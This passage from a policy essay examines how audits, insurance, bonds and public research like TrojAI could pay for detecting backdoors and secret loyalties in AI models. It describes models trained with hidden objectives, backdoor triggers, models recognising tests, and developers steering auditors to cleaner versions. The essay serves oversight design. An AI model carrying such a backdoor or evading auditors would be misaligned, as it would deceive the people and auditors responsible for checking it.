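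Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative that Rahman proposed in 2012, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need this in Gujarat, because pollution varies by itself and anyone can measure it again. For hidden defects, this may be the only way to find out how good an auditor is.

Random assignment also works better in a large market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If three firms were qualified to audit six AI developers, each firm would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon, and might want other work from it in the meantime. Assigning auditors for several years at a time would help, since learning how a developer works is expensive. It would also help to ban auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit, as American law partly does for financial auditors.

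Having few auditors may help, because a well-known auditor has more reputation to lose. The history of credit ratings gives reason to doubt how much. A few large agencies dominate that business, and bond issuers pay most of them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

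Someone must also act on bad results. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten. Honest reports would have achieved much less without that threat. In the running example, a developer that bears 5% of the harm ignores even a correct alarm, so a truthful auditor alone wouldn't change its decision.

The fee also has to cover the cost of a real search. A fee far below the cost of the work described in the audit is a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat.

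### What the White House Accord and the draft laws provide

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has four parts: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, or "morally binding" in the phrase quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

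The accord originally had no deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

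The companies therefore have to hire auditors at least a month before the standards are due, and the companies will set those standards themselves. The table compares these terms with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Decision | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | White House Accord deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The company |
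| What the auditor can examine | The plant, on dates agreed in advance | The same | Not specified |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, mostly on paper | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | Not specified |
| Who sees the report | The plant and the regulator | The same | Not specified; a board committee reviews compliance |

The accord could still do some good, because hiring an auditor gives someone outside the company a reason to ask questions, and a company could choose to give its auditor full access. But on the two decisions that the deadlines settle, the accord matches the system that failed in Gujarat.

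Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Without licences, a developer could hire a new and friendly firm, and no agency could bar a bad one from auditing. One reason to wait is that strict entry rules would worsen a shortage of auditors. The Common Criteria also show that a licence means little if nobody is willing to withdraw it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that industry bodies accredit auditors. Insurers, who have money at stake, could then use the audit reports when deciding whom to cover.

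The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go much further and place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported. The developer would then have no say in who examines it and no fee to withhold. On-site evaluators could also see training data and records that a visitor might never hear about. The Orange Book suggests that this arrangement might cause delays, especially if government salaries can't attract enough specialists. Evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may also adopt their views, so the government would need to rotate the evaluators and check their work too.

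Another proposal is to grade audits by how deeply the auditor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

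Grades would stop a developer from presenting a quick look as a full inspection. Auditors may not offer grades unprompted. Edelman cites a theoretical result that a certifier generally prefers to reveal only whether a product meets some minimum standard. The level of audit a buyer needs also depends on the defect it fears. If outsiders poisoned the training data, the developer wants to know, so an audit that depends on its cooperation may be enough. If an executive ordered a secret loyalty, the company may be deceiving the auditor, and only the highest level is meant for that case.

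### What a weak audit would look like

Suppose a developer hires a firm to look for hidden defects and gives it an ordinary account on the public service. They agree on the dates and topics a month ahead. The firm holds 10,000 conversations with the model and reports that it found no hidden defects. A buyer would learn very little from this report, even if it were completely accurate.

Limiting the auditor to an account is the most obvious problem, because it rules out every test that needs the model's files. In the AuditBench experiments, an agent that could only chat with the model found the defect in about a third of runs, even though every model had one. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports a similar result with human investigators. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the parameters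 and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model through an online interface, failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it is what the theory predicts.

An auditor with a public account also can't be sure which model is answering. The developer could direct the auditor's account to a cleaner version, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently in the laboratory. As a partial solution, the auditor can examine the model's files on the developer's premises and record their digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The auditor can then return without notice to check that the public service runs the same files. The auditor would also need to see the instructions and filters the developer adds around the model.

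Advance notice gives a dishonest developer time to prepare. Plants in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance under both systems, and Duflo and colleagues point out that they could have switched on their pollution controls just for the day. Only the re-checks were unannounced. An AI auditor could also test without notice by mixing its questions into ordinary customer traffic from accounts that the developer can't identify. This would also make it a little harder for the model to recognise a test.

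Even with full access and no notice, a clean report means little if nobody knows how often the auditor catches real defects. In the running example, 1% of models have a hidden defect and the test wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. An auditor that catches 60% of defects and one that catches only 10% would issue identical clean reports, but a pass from the first lowers the chance of a defect from 1% to 0.42%, while a pass from the second lowers it only to 0.95%.

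### Testing auditors with planted defects

We can tell those two auditors apart by giving them models with known defects and counting how many they find. Airports already test their staff this way. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' ordinary records could not have shown this, because they don't include the weapons that screeners miss.

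A blind trial for AI auditors could work as follows:

1. A body independent of both the developers and the auditors takes copies of a model and plants defects in some of them. It gives the others harmless extra training, so that signs of tampering don't give the answer away.
2. It sends the copies to auditors as if they were ordinary jobs, mixed with real ones.
3. The auditors report what they found, and the body compares their reports with its sealed records.
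4. It publishes each auditor's detection rate for each kind of defect, along with its false alarms, and bases part of the auditor's pay on the results.

A careful auditor that catches 60% of defects will still miss some, so a single miss doesn't show that an auditor was careless. A careful auditor would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time, so five straight misses would be good grounds for withdrawing a licence. But if the defects were as hard to find as the hardest in AuditBench, where the success rate was 22%, a careful auditor would miss five in a row more than a quarter of the time. The licensing body would then need to see about 18 straight misses on planted defects to reach the same confidence.

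Rechecking a fifth of the work was enough in Gujarat because auditors there took thousands of readings. An AI auditor might examine two real models a year, so most of its jobs would have to be trials on copies of models, some with planted defects. Suppose six developers each paid $5 million a year into a central pool, and each job cost $1 million, as in the running example. The pool would pay for 30 jobs a year. Three auditors would each do ten, examining two real models, five copies with planted defects and three copies without.

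The pool could be worth its $30 million cost, even though it sounds wasteful. The test in the running example is worth about $10.9 million to society for each model, or $65 million for six, before counting its cost. This comparison assumes that developers act on the alarms, and that auditors wouldn't search properly without the trials. Trials on smaller models would cost less but would reveal less about how the auditor performs on large ones.

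The results would still be rough. An auditor that caught 12 of 20 planted defects could have a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%. If it caught 60 of 100, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%. Auditors could reach 100 planted defects only by pooling several years of trials, and the models and tests would keep changing during that time.

A high score would also show only that an auditor can find defects like those in the trial. Planted defects may be easier to find than accidental ones, and designers can only plant the kinds they have thought of. Auditors would learn the designers' habits, so the designs would have to change regularly and stay secret. Anyone publishing a detection rate should therefore describe the types of defect tested, but not their triggers.

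False alarms are harder to count than misses because the body knows which defects it planted, but not whether the original model already had others. If an auditor flags a copy with no planted defect, the auditor may have made a mistake or found a real problem. Somebody would have to investigate each alarm, and if several auditors independently reported the same behaviour, the developer should check its own model before anyone lowered the auditors' scores.

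The trials would also need the developers' help, because the independent body can't plant defects in a closed model without access to its parameters. Developers shouldn't plant the defects themselves, since they could choose easy ones or warn an auditor they liked. The body could work on the developer's computers under supervision, but then some employees would know that a trial was under way. The body would also be creating harmful versions of powerful models, so it would have to keep them offline and delete them afterwards.

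Published detection rates could also make it easier to hold auditors responsible. Edelman suggests that certifiers should be liable when their checks fall below a reasonable standard of care, but a court would struggle to decide what a reasonable auditor should find in a language model. If most auditors caught a certain kind of backdoor in the trials and one repeatedly missed it, the court could compare that auditor's results with the others'.

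## Requiring developers to carry insurance

The main argument for requiring developers to insure against the harm their models do is that an insurer would have to pay for that harm, so it has good reason to act on an unfavorable audit report that a developer could ignore. The main argument against is that an insured developer has less to lose from a defect, and so less reason to look for one. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether the insurer can tell a carefully tested model from an untested one.

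### How insurance changes the decision to test

In the running example, a model has a 1% chance of a hidden defect that would do $2 billion of harm. Suppose the courts would make the developer pay for all of it, and the developer insures the full amount. Ignoring overheads and profit, the insurer charges $20 million. Charging the same premium whether or not the developer tests creates moral hazard, because the developer gains nothing from testing and so skips a test it would have bought without insurance.

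Now suppose the insurer charges $20 million for an untested model, but $8 million if the developer runs the test and repairs the model whenever the alarm sounds. The developer saves $12 million in premiums and spends $2.11 million on the test and its alarms. Even an 11% discount would make testing worthwhile.

The insurer has to check that the developer both runs the test and acts on its alarms. Otherwise an insured developer could collect the discount and release the model despite an alarm, because a repair would cost it $20 million and a claim would cost it nothing. Each ignored alarm would cost the insurer about $216 million in expected claims.

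An insurer that can't check any of this can make the developer pay a deductible, the first part of any loss. In the example, a deductible of about $350 million would make the test worth buying without any inspection, if victims can trace the harm and the developer can pay.

Monitoring can also make the people who are insured behave more safely. Some American car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Trout cites a study in which the drivers who accepted were already safer than average and then became 30% safer.

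Insurers sometimes pay for research too. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) uses fire insurance to explain the motive. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. A company that insures the whole street pays fewer claims when a fire doesn't spread. The $12 million detection method in the earlier example, worth $3 million to each of ten developers, would be worth $30 million to a company that insured all ten. If ten insurers covered one developer each, they would have the same free-riding problem as the developers.

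### Two decades of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers have had a chance to do all this for computer security, and mostly failed. Most early policies covered only breaches of personal data because so few attacks were reported. Later policies covered more, but attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

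Insurers also struggled to judge how secure each customer was. They sent out long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its defences. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if some of its accounts didn't have it. An inspection would have told the insurer more, but customers disliked inspections and could go to a less demanding rival. Insurers therefore based most premiums on revenue and industry, so companies that spent more on security saved little on their premiums.

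After an attack, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes kept investigators' findings out of the record so that nobody could use them in court. This reduced the company's liability without making it safer, and it deprived insurers of data on which defences had worked.

A questionnaire would be even less informative about hidden defects. In the running example, a developer whose test catches 60% of defects and one whose test catches 10% could both truthfully answer that they test, but the insurer should expect claims of $8 million from the first and $18 million from the second.

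Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring defences such as multi-factor authentication. Cyber insurance is also profitable. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers roughly $3 billion, yet claims on American cyber policies came to only 32.4% of premiums.

That figure makes cyber insurers look better than they should, because much of the NotPetya loss fell on other kinds of policy. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Trout also concedes that healthy overall profits are weak evidence that insurers priced each customer accurately, and that exclusions and caps on payouts helped to produce those profits. Insurers can therefore profit from a risk for years without reducing it.

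Trout also argues that even crude pricing does some good. If premiums rise with a developer's size and number of users, a developer that expands quickly pays more, which slows the race a little. That may be true, but such a premium gives the developer a reason to release less without giving it any more reason to search for defects.

Evidence about which cyber defences reduce claims is recent. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by removing features they didn't need, were nearly six times less likely to have had an incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication everywhere it mattered were only 1.4 times less likely. The insurer Coalition, which scans its customers' systems, reported that companies with a particular Cisco firewall device exposed to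 the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023.

These are correlations, and a company that hardens its systems probably does other things well too. But they suggest the defence that insurers demanded most often was not the most effective. Insurers needed about two decades and thousands of claims to learn this. They have no comparable record of claims for backdoors in AI models, so for now they would have to estimate what a test is worth from trials with planted defects, like those that could be used to grade auditors.

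### Nuclear plants, factories and fuel tanks

Trout prefers nuclear power as a precedent. In the early days, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't take on the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plants to carry insurance, clarified who was liable, and committed the government to covering the largest losses. Insurers then formed a joint pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and adds surcharges for plants with poor ratings. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and the industry's safety index.

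The most striking evidence comes from a 1981 study, which inferred from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government report put the figure at once in 20,000, and later accident data showed that the insurers had been closer. However, premiums also include charges for uncertainty and for the capital insurers must hold. Unless the study removed those charges completely, it overstated the accident rate insurers expected, and comparing them with a government estimate that proved too low may give them too much credit.

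Trout also credits insurers with part of the more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American plants. Insurers probably deserve some credit, but these figures can't show how much, because federal inspectors visited the same plants throughout and operators set up their own safety institute after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

Workers' compensation has a more mixed record than Trout's account suggests. In the 1910s American states began making employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and Trout reports that injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. But that fall began more than a decade after the first laws and spanned a depression, a world war and much new machinery. Studies that compared states are more informative, and they disagree. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery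 fell after states changed their laws, but Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose. One likely reason is that miners worked in small groups far underground, where supervision was expensive.

The best evidence for insurance comes from petrol stations. American law requires the owners of underground fuel tanks to show they can pay for leaks. Many states set up public funds that met this requirement for a flat fee, regardless of the tank's age or condition. Michigan closed its fund in the 1990s, and owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years.

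Michigan's insurers could do this because a tank's age and construction are easy to check and predict leaks well. A factory inspector can likewise see that a machine has no guard. Insurers have no such visible signs of a hidden defect in an AI model, so they are more like the mine owners who couldn't see what happened underground. Better detection tests would therefore have to come before the insurance, or at least alongside it.

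Trout reviewed pollution insurance and found that it sometimes made small, frequent spills worse. But it seems to have reduced harm from rare, catastrophic spills, apparently because one bad claim could ruin the insurer. This supports Trout's view that an insurance mandate should focus on catastrophes.

### When everyone uses the same model

Insurance normally works because few customers have losses at the same time. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. In an average year, the insurer pays for ten losses, or $100 million. European rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the losses are independent, the insurer needs enough to cover 19 of them, or $190 million.

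Now suppose all the firms use the same AI model, and the 1% is the annual chance that a defect in it harms them all. Claims still average $100 million a year, but there are none in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The insurer needs enough money to pay the full $10 billion in that year.

Investors want a return for putting that money at risk. The table assumes they want 10% a year on whatever the insurer holds above its average claims.

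| How the 1,000 firms are exposed | Money the insurer needs | Premium per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $190 million | $109,000 |
| Three equally popular models that fail independently | $3.3 billion | $420,000 |
| One shared model | $10 billion | $1.09 million |

Each firm's average loss is $100,000 in every row. The middle row is closest to the real market, where, according to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments. That row may be too optimistic, since the same poisoned web pages could end up in several developers' training data. The bottom row may be too pessimistic, because an attacker with a backdoor might use it against only a few chosen victims.

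When many firms use the same model, an insurer that covers them all also has more reason to test it than any one firm does. A single firm with an expected annual loss of $100,000 would not pay $1 million to test the model. But if the test caught 60% of defects and the developer repaired them, a company that insured 1,000 such firms would save $60 million a year in expected claims. It would therefore have good reason to pay for the test, provided the developer gave it access to the model.

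In practice, insurers are more likely to avoid the risk. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses from upstream model providers' failures for now, because nobody can yet insure such losses safely. This is sensible for insurers, but one that doesn't pay for defects in the underlying model has no reason to look for them, so pressure to test would have to come from whoever insures the developer.

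### What insurers sold in 2026

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, and insurers generally paid for AI losses as they would for any others. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this "silent" cover is ending. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy if they arise out of generative AI. A narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation, and a third applies to product liability (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

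*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April, The Information, a technology news site, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because the complaint mentioned AI.

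The 80% figure counts permissions to use exclusions, not policies that contain them. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. Jergler reports that nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until customers renew their policies. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry will prove exaggerated because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow.

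Silent cover has disappeared suddenly before. Until September 2001, American commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. After the attacks cost them $32.5 billion, insurers excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. According to Trout, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

A few specialists sell policies written for AI. According to CSIS, Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, covers up to $50 million. Developers need far more. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that its IPO filing warned that a catastrophic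 incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

None of these policies is known to base its price on a search for backdoors or secret loyalties, though three come close in different ways:

- Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. A backdoor that responds to one input in a million leaves average accuracy almost unchanged, so it would probably never trigger a payment.
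- AXA XL covers data poisoning, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. Customers of services such as ChatGPT can't buy it, though they are the least able to check for themselves.
- AIUC insures AI agents only if they meet its own safety standard, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. This is the nearest thing to insurance that pays for testing, but a pass would lower the expected cost of hidden defects only if the tests can find them.

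CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents and a working group of state and federal officials to stop exclusions from becoming too broad. It also proposes that Congress prepare a government backstop for the largest losses and that governments license independent bodies to verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the research.

Verifiers could give insurers the inspections that cyber insurance lacked. Connecticut will license up to five of them in a trial that starts in July 2027. Under a bill in Ohio, however, courts would presume that a verified developer is not liable for harm of the kind the verifier checked. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier, or hid a risk discovered later. If an honest verifier missed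 a backdoor, people harmed by the backdoor would probably get nothing, and the developer would have no reason to hire a better verifier. CSIS mainly wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI, and a rule can do that without increasing the number of defects found.

### What a mandate should require

Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that the market will not produce good AI insurance by itself. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer reporting rules, while Trout would require developers to buy insurance. But Trout warns that a careless mandate would achieve almost nothing.

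| | Mandate Trout expects to fail | Mandate Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named risks |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong, independent insurers |

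Under the first mandate, insurers would compete for the new market with low prices and learn about the risk from claims as they came in. Under the second, a single claim could seriously damage an insurer, so it would have to study the risk before selling any cover.

The list of harms that developers must insure against needs particular care for hidden defects. Trout's examples are weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure and risks from the widespread use of AI agents. These would cover a backdoor used to shut down a power grid, but not a secret loyalty that slanted a model's advice. Trout accepts that insurance, like the liability law behind it, works poorly for harm that is diffuse or hard to trace.

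Insurers also usually refuse to pay for harm that the customer intended, which could leave victims without compensation if an executive ordered the defect. Many also exclude acts of war. Merck spent years in court with its insurers over whether that exclusion applied to the NotPetya cyberattack, before settling in January 2024. A backdoor planted by a foreign intelligence service would raise the same dispute. The law could require insurers to pay victims first and let them recover the money from whoever was responsible.

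Insurance can also fail to cover harm that appears late, because many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. An attacker might wait years to use a backdoor, and by then the developer could have changed insurers or closed. Open-weight models make this worse, since people can keep using them long after the developer has withdrawn them. Cover should therefore last as long as people are likely to use the model.

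The right limit depends on what the insurance is for. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, and that the market would fail well before $2 billion. At that price, a $2 billion policy would cost $120–200 million a year, compared with an expected loss of $20 million in the running example. Such an expensive policy can give a developer a strong reason to test if the insurer cuts the premium in proportion to the risk. A test that removed 60% of the risk would then save at least $72 million a year. If the insurer ignored the test, the developer would pay the full premium and have no reason to run it.

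A $2 billion limit would help much less with the largest disasters. In the earlier example of a judgment-proof developer, the $100 million test was worth buying only if about $17 billion was at stake. The developer's own $10 billion plus a $2 billion policy comes to only $12 billion. In such cases the policy would help mainly by having an outsider inspect the model, since the developer still wouldn't face the full cost.

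Trout would ban "pure captives", which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have considered them. A captive can offer its parent a discount for testing, but the discount only moves money within the same company.

Trout's first choice is a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. Suppose six equal developers form one and share every loss equally. A developer whose model does $2 billion of harm pays a sixth (16.7%), just below the 17.6% at which it would buy the test, so each developer would skip the test if left alone. But all six would gain from a rule that made everyone test. Each would spend $2.11 million on its own test and alarms, and would save $12 million as its share of the harm that the six tests prevented. A mutual can write and enforce such a rule, which six separate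 companies can't easily do.

This arrangement also has weaknesses. Developers would have to show their security problems to an organisation that their rivals partly own. A mutual might overcharge newcomers, though American law forbids it to boycott them. Trout points out that under negligence law a monopoly insurer may not want safety standards to rise. A better backdoor test would raise the standard courts expect of every member, so the mutual might prefer that nobody invent one. Strict liability for the covered harms would remove that motive.

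If the developers won't form a mutual, Trout would have the government require insurers to set up a joint pool, like the one for nuclear power. The pool would cost developers more than a mutual and probably invest less in prevention. But AI companies wouldn't own it, so it might inspect them more strictly.

A mandate must also cover testing, since otherwise insurers may fall back on questionnaires. The law could require insurers to base part of the premium on a search for defects by an auditor with a published detection rate, and to make cover conditional on the developer repairing the model after an alarm. It needn't name a particular scan, which would soon be out of date. To prevent the practice that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, investigators should give their findings after an incident to the insurer and the regulator, even if lawyers advise against it.

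The mandate would still miss some models. An American law could hardly make a Chinese developer insure a model it gives away. For those models, the law would have to require insurance from large companies that build products on them.

### The government as last resort

Some losses are too large for any insurer, so most proposals have the government back the private market. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 did this in the United States after the September 11 attacks. CSIS cites an insurance industry warning that the act works as a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness. CSIS prefers the layered system used for nuclear power, in which each operator carries insurance up to a limit, all operators contribute to a common pool after an accident, and the government pays only beyond that. One rough proposal for AI would combine about $500 million of private insurance with an industry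 pool in the low tens of billions.

Suppose the pool is $20 billion and a defect does $100 billion of harm. The industry would pay $20.5 billion and the government the remaining $79.5 billion. If each model has a 1% chance per year of such a defect, the free government cover is a subsidy of $795 million a year per model. The government cover would compensate victims whom a bankrupt developer could not, but it would not lead anyone to search for defects.

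The industry's share of the losses could give developers a reason to test. Together they would stand to lose more than $17 billion, the point at which the $100 million test is worth buying, so they should want every member to run it. Each developer would still hope to avoid the cost of its own test. If six developers shared the pool equally, the one responsible would pay about $3.8 billion, including its own cover. If the law capped its liability at that amount, it would lose less than the $10 billion it would have lost without the scheme. A backstop with such a cap therefore needs compulsory tests even more than ordinary insurance does.

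The law would also have to define what counts as an AI catastrophe. CSIS points out that a nuclear accident happens at a known site under a single regulator, while a defective model could harm thousands of otherwise unrelated businesses. If the definition is vague, victims could wait years for compensation while lawyers argue about it.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises the money from investors in advance. Insurers have long used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI:

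1. A developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, which works like a premium.
3. If a defined catastrophe, the trigger, occurs, some or all of the money goes to cover the damage.
4. If it doesn't, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

Because the money is set aside in advance, many claims arriving at once won't bankrupt the insurer. But investors charge a lot for a risk they don't understand. AI Frontiers assumes that they would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, for a total fee of 10–14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise roughly $350–500 million. That is at most a quarter of the harm in the running example, though the proposal suggests that the market could grow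 to $3–5 billion within years.

The fee would depend partly on an index of each developer's safety. At a 10% fee, each developer's $10 million buys $100 million of cover. A good result would have to lower the fee by at least 2.1 percentage points to repay the $2.11 million cost of the test and its alarms. If investors believed that the test removed 60% of the risk and kept charging the same multiple of expected losses, the fee would fall by 6 points. The incentive could therefore be strong enough, but the index would have to reflect how well the test works, and investors are no better placed than insurers to find that out.

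The rest of the policy's design depends on what triggers a payout. A court award is an accurate trigger, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money faster but would miss a backdoor that did its damage quietly. Insurers could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. That avoids arguments over whose model was at fault, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them.

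If the bonds are to satisfy a legal duty to insure, a regulator or another independent body should define the trigger. Some supporters would let each developer write its own, on the theory that investors would demand a higher return for a bad trigger. But investors lose their money when the trigger is met, so they should accept a lower return if it is so narrow that it will almost never be met. The developer would then pay less, and only the victims would be worse off.

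AI bonds also have two problems that hurricane bonds mostly avoid. The first is that an AI disaster would probably push down technology shares just as the bondholders lost their money, whereas a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. The second is that someone could cause a disaster for profit. A person who had planted a backdoor in a model could bet that the bonds would fall in price, and then use the backdoor.

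## Paying for detection with public money, bounties and purchasing rules

Liability and insurance make it more expensive to miss a hidden defect, and governments and large buyers can also make defects cheaper to find. They can fund better tests, reward people who report defects, or buy only from developers that have searched for them.

In the running example, a developer that bears 5% of the harm ignores the test's alarms even if the test is free, because only about one alarm in nine is right. If publicly funded research cuts the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, more than half of the alarms are right, and the developer acts on them. On average, the test then saves the developer $600,000 in losses and its alarms cost $219,000, so the developer would pay about $380,000 for a test that costs $1 million. A subsidy of the remaining $620,000 gets the test done, and society gains about $10.8 million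 after paying for it.

Without the research, a subsidy covering the full price of the test would achieve nothing, because this developer ignores alarms until the false alarm rate falls below about 2.4%. The subsidy is needed too, because even a test that never raised a false alarm would be worth only $0.48 million to the developer, which wouldn't buy it unaided. Somebody also has to prove that the false alarm rate is as low as 0.5%, which takes testing about 600 clean models without a single false alarm. A public institute could do that once for everyone, but a single buyer has little reason to, because detection methods are a public good.

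### What TrojAI set out to do and found

The largest public test of backdoor detection so far is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It began in 2020 to produce software that could inspect a finished model and estimate the probability that it had a backdoor. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) set out two years of work. A second phase began in 2022 and added more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors. Teams were still submitting detectors in 2024.

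The announcement also gives the best indication of the programme's cost. The plan was to support 8–10 senior researchers for a fifth of their time, plus 16–20 students and junior researchers each year. That is roughly 20 full-time people, or about $4 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each. The government's own test teams and the later expansion would have added to this.

IARPA planned the work in increasingly difficult stages. In the first, research teams would study about 1,000 small image-recognition models, half of them with backdoors. They would then hand over their detection software, and a separate team would run it on 100 models the researchers had never seen. The score for each model was −ln(q), where q is the probability the software gave to the right answer. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.693 and full confidence in the right answer scores 0, so the target was 0.347, halfway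 between them.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that two approaches to detection emerged. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best when the models are small and the tester has others to compare them with. The other reconstructs the trigger from the model's behaviour. It needs far more computing, but was arguably more successful in the contests, especially as the models grew.

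A detector's published score can overstate how well it works. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly distinguished backdoored models from clean ones, but every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and performance dropped only slightly in an earlier round with a different task. Still, a less reliable backdoor is useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

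False alarms were a problem throughout. Some came from clean models that had accidentally learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues also describe completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger than that.

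Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, told SIGNAL Media in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* that the programme had produced just over 150 publications and that outside researchers were using its test data. Reese is hardly a neutral judge of its value, but the programme produced shared test models and a frank account of failures, which a company selling a scanner has little reason to supply. A $20 million programme that achieved the improvement in the running example would pay for itself once it led to two more tests, but TrojAI did not achieve that improvement for large models.

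### What public institutes have to spend

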